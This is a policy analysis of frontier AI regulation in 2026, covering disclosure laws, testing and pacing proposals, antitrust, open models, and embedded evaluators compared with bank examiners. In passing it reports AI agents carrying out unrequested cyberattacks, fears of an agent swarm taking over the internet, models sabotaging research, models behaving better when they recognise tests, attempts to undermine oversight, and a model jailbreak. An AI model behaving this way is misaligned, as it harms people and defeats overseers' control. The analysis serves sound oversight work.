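### What compliance costs and who avoids it

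There are no good public figures for what developers spend to comply with these laws, but the $500 million revenue threshold limits how heavy the burden can be. The table shows three assumed levels of yearly spending as a share of revenue.

| Yearly compliance cost | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $5 billion | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
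| $5 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $25 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The amount in the middle row would cover ten specialists at $300,000 each and $2 million of audits. That seems generous for documents that leading developers already mostly produced, though a company starting from nothing would need more. The three laws also overlap so much that complying with all three should cost far less than three times as much as complying with one. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audits begin. Large developers also pay a share of what New York and Illinois spend to administer their laws.

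The cost is still a larger share of revenue for a company just above the threshold than for a giant. But that company would have to spend $125 million a year for the cost to reach 25 percent of its revenue, as it does for the small firm in the invented example of safety tests.

The penalties are small for the same reason. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that could receive one, and 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A state could fine a company for several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine. Even so, a large developer losing a race to release a model might find it worthwhile to violate its framework.

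These laws do not cover most AI companies. A company is not a frontier developer if it only builds products on someone else's model or fine-tunes an open-weight model with modest computing power. The Illinois amendment adds that when an unaffiliated company modifies a model, the original developer is not responsible as the developer of the modified version. But a large corporation cannot avoid the main duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts.

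### Safety and entry so far

Nobody has measured the laws' effect on accidents. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect. California's emergency office must begin publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in January 2027. Catastrophes are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the laws work, and a rise in reported incidents could mean either more danger or better reporting.

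Counting published frameworks would also overstate the law's benefit, since the leading developers had them before it. Better measures would be whether developers that used to publish little now publish more, and whether the leaders make their promises vaguer now that a state can enforce them. Disclosure could plausibly improve safety, because employees, researchers and customers can compare what a company does with what it said it would do, but for now this is a prediction.

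The effect on entry is also unmeasured, but it is easier to predict because we can compare compliance costs with the other costs of entering. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Even if a newcomer with less than $500 million in revenue spent $1 million on its short reports, that would add less than 1 percent to the training cost. Computing power is therefore a far greater barrier than the disclosure laws, and no state official can refuse the newcomer permission to launch.

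This could change as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation fell by half every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million after four years, and many more small companies would be frontier developers. Inflation and growth will also bring more companies above $500 million in revenue, where the full duties begin. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

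## Proposals of 2026 for mandatory testing and a slower pace of AI development

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked for much more than disclosure. Anthropic called for outside testing of the most capable models and for government power to block dangerous ones, and both companies proposed that developers agree to limit their progress. Congress had passed none of this by early December. The evidence on costs and motives therefore comes mostly from the proposals themselves, and nobody can yet measure an effect on accidents or on new firms' entry into the market.

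Without waiting for a new law, the federal government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The companies have therefore already seen how a power to block models can work without published rules.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that the blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into national law. OpenAI already had to obey California's law, so this part of the blueprint would probably have added little to its obligations.

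Anthropic (2026) went further on 10 June with its Advanced AI Framework. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to:

- test their models in four risk areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse
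- publish a risk report at least every six months
- let an independent evaluator see the unredacted report, examine their most capable models and publish any disagreement
- report serious incidents within 15 days

The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. At the chip prices assumed earlier for those laws, a training run of that size would cost only about $14 million, so coverage depends mostly on the financial tests. The spending test would cover a laboratory with billions from investors but no customers, which has only light duties under the state laws. The framework also requires a report when someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. Like California's law, it requires a report of loss of control only if someone has died or been injured.

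In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic had come to want more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required useless work and missed the real risks. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that models could threaten computer security on a national scale. Amodei wanted a regulator that could keep unsafe models off the market, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with unsafe aircraft.

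The proposals for a slower pace came in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

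On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on OpenAI's behalf that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would move over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

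### What the government did

An executive order in early June set up voluntary cybersecurity testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that companies may give the government a model to test up to 30 days before its planned release.

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The government cited a "jailbreak" of one of them, Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's severity and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump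 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice.

This is an odd kind of licensing, because no statute specifies what a company must prove. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. The 19 days offline hurt one of the leading companies, so the episode is poor evidence that those companies control the government. But secret standards are probably worse for newcomers, which have less access to officials and, like small drug companies, are less able to survive a delay.

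The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Amodei writes that it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

Of several competing bills in Congress, the main one on testing is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), licensed outside assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government mandatory access to frontier models, but developers could release them without approval and would not have to fix problems found in testing.

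### Outside tests and who chooses the tester

If outside testing and the related reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 4 percent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million from AI and 0.04 percent from one that earns $50 billion. A company below both of the framework's financial thresholds would pay nothing. As under the state laws, companies just above the threshold would bear the heaviest burden for their size. The cost would still be small compared with their spending on computing, and any company covered by the spending test has a research budget of at least $1 billion.

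Testing could prevent harm if evaluators find a dangerous ability before the public can use it. Testing does less to prevent harm that begins inside the company, such as when an unreleased model sabotages research. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by covering internal use in the risk reports.

A test's value depends on the evaluator, and Anthropic's position on evaluators has shifted. The June framework warned that companies might shop for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested licences, government ratings, pooled funding and the random assignment of highly rated evaluators. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and set no standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research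 group, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

The draft prohibited payment that depended on the result. But a company can pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one the next year, so evaluators still have a reason to please the company. The resulting weak testing would cost every developer little, and the public would lose the most.

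The opposite danger is that the tests become a long list of tasks with little connection to risk. Amodei warns, based on experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, that low-value requirements could easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. A large firm can handle this wasted work more easily than its smaller competitors, so useless tests would do more to entrench large firms than to improve safety.

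### The power to block a model

Anthropic's June framework listed several possible grounds for blocking a model but left open how the government should do it. The October draft was narrower on almost every point.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Standards, and perhaps licences | Register and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people |
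| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court only |
| Weight of the evaluator's finding | Can justify a block | No deference from the court |

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft matches the proposals in its subjects and in the option to require a court order, which the framework had mentioned, but differs in how hard a block would be.

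If a model added a 1 percent chance each year of a biological attack that would do $500 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $5 billion a year, yet a court might reasonably find that no attack was imminent. Under the draft, the court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, observed that the court would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

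Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. On this provision, then, the critics are alleging corrosive capture, which weakens regulation, rather than a rule that burdens rivals.

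The events of June suggest a motive for the draft. Hashim attributes it to a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic was worried about arbitrary decisions before it lost its models, and Amodei had already asked for protection against political favouritism in his June essay. The worry is also reasonable, since an official who can block any model can punish a company for its politics or help its competitors.

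Court review can address this worry without the draft's other provisions. For example, a law could let an agency block a model for a few weeks on an evaluator's finding, then require the agency to persuade a judge to uphold the block. The June framework included almost exactly this option, with temporary remedies that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Anthropic therefore had a less permissive way to protect itself but left it out of the text it gave to Congress.

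Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Those provisions would cost Anthropic money too, so the draft was more than an attempt to avoid regulation.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would give people time to examine the model, making it less likely that any hidden faults would carry over to its successor.

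Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

How much a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up its research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and the model immediately makes its research 50 percent faster. While it waits, the company works at the old speed.

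| Wait | Research progress lost over six months |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% |
| 60 days | 11% |
| 90 days | 16% |

If a weaker company's new model makes research only 10 percent faster, the company loses about 4.5 percent of its progress during a 90-day wait. So the speed limit would restrict the leaders first and most, as its defenders say, and help companies just behind them catch up. It might also stop one of those companies from overtaking the leaders with a sudden burst of automated research, but the same wait would apply to everyone.

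If a law bars a developer from using its new model for research, but the developer has already released the model, competitors could use it for their own research. Lawmakers would then have to either restrict how customers use AI, which is much harder to check, or accept that releasing a model helps rivals more than its maker.

Based on Laufer and colleagues' model, we would expect the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days from a company that will wait longer if its rivals must wait too. The difference would fit a cartel equally well, so it does not prove that the motive is safety.

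Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85. Investors may have thought that regulation would protect the company, that a reputation for caution would win customers, or simply that two weeks would cost very little. One morning's share price is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Foreign competitors are a harder problem. An American limit on the pace of development would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei admits that checking compliance by authoritarian governments is difficult. Part of his answer is to hold Chinese developers back by tightening export controls on advanced chips. That would raise foreign rivals' costs without raising Anthropic's, unlike the Basel Accord, which at least held American and Japanese banks to the same capital ratio. The security argument for the controls may still be right, but a company in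 Anthropic's position would have a commercial reason to make it even if it were wrong.

### Capability limits and how to measure them

Altman and Brockman's proposal needs a measure of how capable a model is. The suggested one, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word, and

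perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity allowed.

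Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, takes little computation to measure, and has fallen steadily across generations of models as developers used more computing power. An outsider with access to the model could check it on text that the developer had never seen.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it as a measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what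 they can do.

A developer could also worsen a model's perplexity on purpose. Suppose a model always gives the correct word a probability of 60 percent, for a perplexity of 1.67. If the developer flattens the predictions so that the correct word gets 40 percent, perplexity rises to 2.5, but the model still picks that word every time because it still ranks first. German banks had less direct control over their default estimates and still produced ones that suited them.

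Kaplan's objections count against the measure, not against limits in general. A regulator could use several measures, including tests of dangerous tasks that developers do not see in advance. But the choice of measure also affects competition, since each company has a reason to prefer one that puts it far from the limit. Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but the argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on who makes it.

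A fixed limit would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. A limit that is raised for each company that proves its safeguards would help followers less, because each company would have to pay for its own proof. The leader could pass first and then sell a better model than anyone else is allowed to offer. Regulators might also decide its applications faster, as they do for drug companies they already know.

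### Permission to coordinate

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to produce less or to delay better products, and an agreement among AI companies to slow development could easily look like a violation. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Supporters of slower development have sought an antitrust exemption.

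In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The effort involved Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. It began before Amodei called for pacing in his essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The economic case against an exemption is strong. R Street's estimate implies that prices for generative models fall by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a customer who spends $1 million a year would pay $360,000 for the same quality two years later. If a pact among the leading companies slowed the fall to 20 percent a year, the customer would pay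 $640,000. The companies would also spend less on racing each other, and they could describe the whole arrangement as caution.

A narrower antitrust exemption could let companies exchange safety information and leave decisions about pace to the government. Sharing news of a new jailbreak or a model that has escaped its controls does little to reduce competition, and it benefits customers. Agreements on release dates or the size of training runs are much closer to an ordinary cartel.

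The government could also set the pace by statute. Companies do not need an antitrust exemption to obey a law requiring each of them to wait 90 days, and legislators would hear from customers and smaller developers as well as from the companies that want to slow down. But a statute might take too long. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law in the three years since Altman first asked for one, and Amodei thinks the danger could become acute within months. The likely delay is a reason for a temporary exemption under official supervision only if one accepts Amodei's forecast.

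### State laws and liability

A single national law would help smaller developers most, since they have fewer lawyers to keep track of state laws. If the national law is weak, though, preempting state laws removes protection that people already have.

Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Anthropic's framework would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters Congress chose to regulate, and only if the federal rules were at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals.

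Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is mostly similar. But the October draft would also have prevented the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Olney had seen the same advantage in a mild federal railroad regulator. Hashim thought stronger state laws were imminent.

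Anthropic retreated quickly, with its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, saying that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI policy closely, quotes Cimino as adding that the text left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who circulates a bill is in effect asking for what is in it.

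In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this and with Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. The June framework also rejected a safe harbour.

This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's proposals are not purely selfish. A safe harbour would most benefit companies with many users and a lot of money to lose, so a leading company that only wanted to protect itself would ask for one. But this is only a statement of principle, and until Anthropic publishes revised legislative text, the October draft is a better guide to what it would accept in a negotiation.

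Liability cannot replace testing, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident does $500 billion of damage and the company responsible is worth $50 billion, its owners lose at most a tenth of that amount. Small developers have even less to lose, so liability alone would give the weakest incentive to prevent accidents to companies below the framework's financial thresholds, which would also be exempt from testing.

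### Open-weight developers and companies just behind the leaders

Most start-ups would not bear the direct costs of Anthropic's proposals, and the revenue thresholds would rise with inflation. This makes the proposals much milder than requiring every developer to have a licence. The companies most at risk from entrenchment are those that release their models' weights and the few that spend more than $1 billion a year but have not caught up with the leading firms.

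One provision of the framework that has received little attention would help the leaders against both groups. It calls for channels through which developers can report "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which is a cheap way to copy much of its ability. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, so there is a safety reason to track the practice. But distillation also helps companies with less money catch up, so the leaders would want to stop it even if every copy were harmless.

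Open-weight developers face a more basic difficulty, because the framework would judge a model's risk after taking its safeguards into account. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and shut off access. Once anyone can download a model, users can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies. An evaluator could therefore pass a closed model and fail an open one with the same abilities. OpenAI's proposed limits would raise the same problem if the adequate safeguards included control over who uses a model.

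Open models are harder to control, which is a real reason to treat them differently, but doing so could still have a large effect on competition. Open models give customers an alternative that no leading company can withdraw or reprice. If the law capped their abilities, the companies that sell closed models would have the market above that cap to themselves. Parekh (2026), in the second part of *AI*, reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on open models and China all year. Nvidia has its own reason to want more developers, since it sells the chips that all these developers use.

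Limiting open models would improve safety only to the extent that the models help people do harm they couldn't do otherwise. Blocking a model mainly protects closed competitors if, with its safeguards removed, it gives a would-be attacker little more than existing tools and textbooks do. But even a large loss of competition may be worth accepting if the model lets an amateur make a dangerous virus. Evaluators could measure how much help a model adds by giving similar groups of people the same harmless stand-in task, with and without the model. A law could require that evidence before officials block an open release.

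## Resident examiners in banks and embedded evaluators in AI companies

A company's own figures may give regulators a flattering picture, as the German banks' default estimates did. One remedy is to put outsiders inside the company. American bank regulators have done this for decades. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners. Both groups see much confidential information, but METR has no power to make Anthropic change anything.

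### How resident examination works

Government examiners work all year in the offices of the largest American banks. Smaller banks get visits, usually every 12 or 18 months. The examiners are employees of a regulator, such as the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The OCC gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes an examiner.

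Examiners have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs, including its loan files and internal risk reports. They rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5, and a bad rating can keep it from expanding. Their agency can remove a bank's executives, order the bank to change its practices, and fine it more than $2 million a day for the worst violations. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

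Bank regulators usually publish formal enforcement orders but keep ratings and examination reports secret. They can keep these secret because they don't have to persuade anyone outside the agency before acting on what they find.

Examiners can still miss serious problems. In early 2012 the OCC had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase while traders in the bank's London office built up positions that lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important data about the trades from its reports to the OCC. Hiding the problem proved expensive for JPMorgan, which paid American and British regulators about $920 million over the affair in 2013.

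### Whether closeness makes examiners lenient

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's team interviewed New York Fed staff and delivered the *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* in 2009. Many interviewees thought supervisors had been too deferential to banks and had not pressed hard enough when they found problems. One described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Staff were also reluctant to disagree with their superiors, and Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they were disruptive.

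This is good evidence of how the place felt to its staff, but Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. The interviews also took place just after a disaster, when people were looking for someone to blame. Some of what Beim found, such as fear of contradicting the boss, could also happen in an agency whose staff never visited a bank.

Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi had a much better comparison in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that the bank doesn't control. If a bank gets a 2 from the state, a 3 from the federal examiners a year later, and then another 2 from the state, the difference is more likely due to the examiners than to the bank. Across many banks and years, such comparisons separate an examiner's strictness from the quality of the banks.

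Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination. Leniency seems to have been harmful, because states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures.

Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap partly to state examiners giving weight to the local economy, and to some extent to their having fewer resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Their study doesn't test resident examination, since state and federal examiners mostly visited these banks rather than being stationed in them. But it does suggest that an examiner's employer and sympathies affect the result even when the law and the bank are the same.

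Three of the same economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, looked at the job question directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using a large collection of public CVs to track people moving between regulators and private employers. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they earned bank jobs by being lenient. The economists think this fits a "schooling" explanation, in which banks hire former regulators because they understand the rules.

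Group-level data on job moves cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer. The schooling explanation is also not entirely reassuring, because if it is right, regulators have a reason to prefer complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable, and such rules burden small firms most. Regulators also left for the private sector more often during booms, when risks may be building up unnoticed.

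American regulators have rules to limit these problems. They generally move lead examiners to another bank after about five years, and since 2005 senior examiners have had to wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. The essay compares this arrangement with banking only once, in a remark that banks sometimes have supervisors "embedded along with employees".

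The arrangement began the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead show this information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions. METR's six staff got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

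Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. They also don't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of a model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds whoever does the evaluating.

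### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman responded to Anthropic's offer on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

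Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the pilot's limits. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results for such models. This restriction leaves a serious gap, because Apollo Research's argument for embedding evaluators depends heavily on the risks of unreleased models.

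Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how redactions affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete findings, including those the public doesn't see.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are checking whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask the evaluators to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,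 they can say so.

This rule would protect OpenAI from publishing an employee's mistake. But a worried employee is often the first sign of trouble, and the rule would give the company some control over whether the public hears about it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an examiner. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for publication delays, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

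The table compares these arrangements with bank examination.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Government regulator | Nonprofit | Four outside organisations |
| Right of access | Set by law | Granted by Anthropic | Agreed with OpenAI for each project |
| Duration | Permanent | Ongoing, while Anthropic allows it | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
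| What they check against | Detailed written rules | Mostly Anthropic's own claims and policies | Questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Power to order changes | Yes, backed by fines | None | None |
| What the public sees | Enforcement orders, but not ratings or reports | Reports, with redactions | Reports, with redactions and possible delays |
| Later jobs at the company | One-year ban for senior examiners | No legal limit | Cooling-off periods by agreement |

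Banks are more secretive than AI companies in this comparison. But an evaluator that cannot fine anyone can rely only on publicity, so each redaction reduces its power.

### The first findings, in November 2026

On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staff and model performance. METR took no payment but used free tokens (processing time on Anthropic's models), mostly to analyse data.

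Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and under a broader right to redact any non-public information, so it is only a partial test of the October arrangement.

The first document reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

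METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees about the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy, which METR thinks those models may already have crossed.

Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference between them, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it. This is good evidence that METR can contradict the company. METR had already done so in May, when it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic then gave METR more access, whether because of that criticism or despite it.

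A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a harder test. METR's main conclusion supported Amodei's campaign for a slower pace. The finding about the threshold was less convenient, but both sides still agreed that the immediate risk was low.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, AI accounted for nearly ten months of the extra year's worth of progress that Anthropic made in one year.

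Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The remaining evidence supports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace of progress, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's confidence that the answer is near 2 depends partly on material that readers can't see, as does its view that nothing obvious will soon stop the acceleration.

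Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason may be sincere, because a detailed account of how to automate research could accelerate a dangerous race. Publishing that account would also give away Anthropic's commercial advantage. The company would probably have redacted much the same material for either reason, so we can't tell from the redactions which one mattered more.

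A committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing evidence in late November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A bank also cannot freely share its examination reports, but the government has read them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic.

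Hidden evidence is a bigger problem in AI than in banking because there is less agreement on how to judge it. A bank examiner can compare a capital ratio with a legal minimum. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" is premature. Other researchers need to see the evidence before they can develop standards. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

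METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. It used that right at the top of the assessment and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Without this disclosure, readers might have assumed the public benchmarks were all the evidence.

### Objections to METR's independence

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Karpf expects embedded evaluators without that legal backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

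The point about legal force is correct, and Amodei partly concedes it by asking governments to make embedded evaluators mandatory. Until they do, a company with something to hide can decline to take part. But moving the job to a government body would not be enough. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes also had no regulatory powers, and that critics worried about their closeness to industry too.

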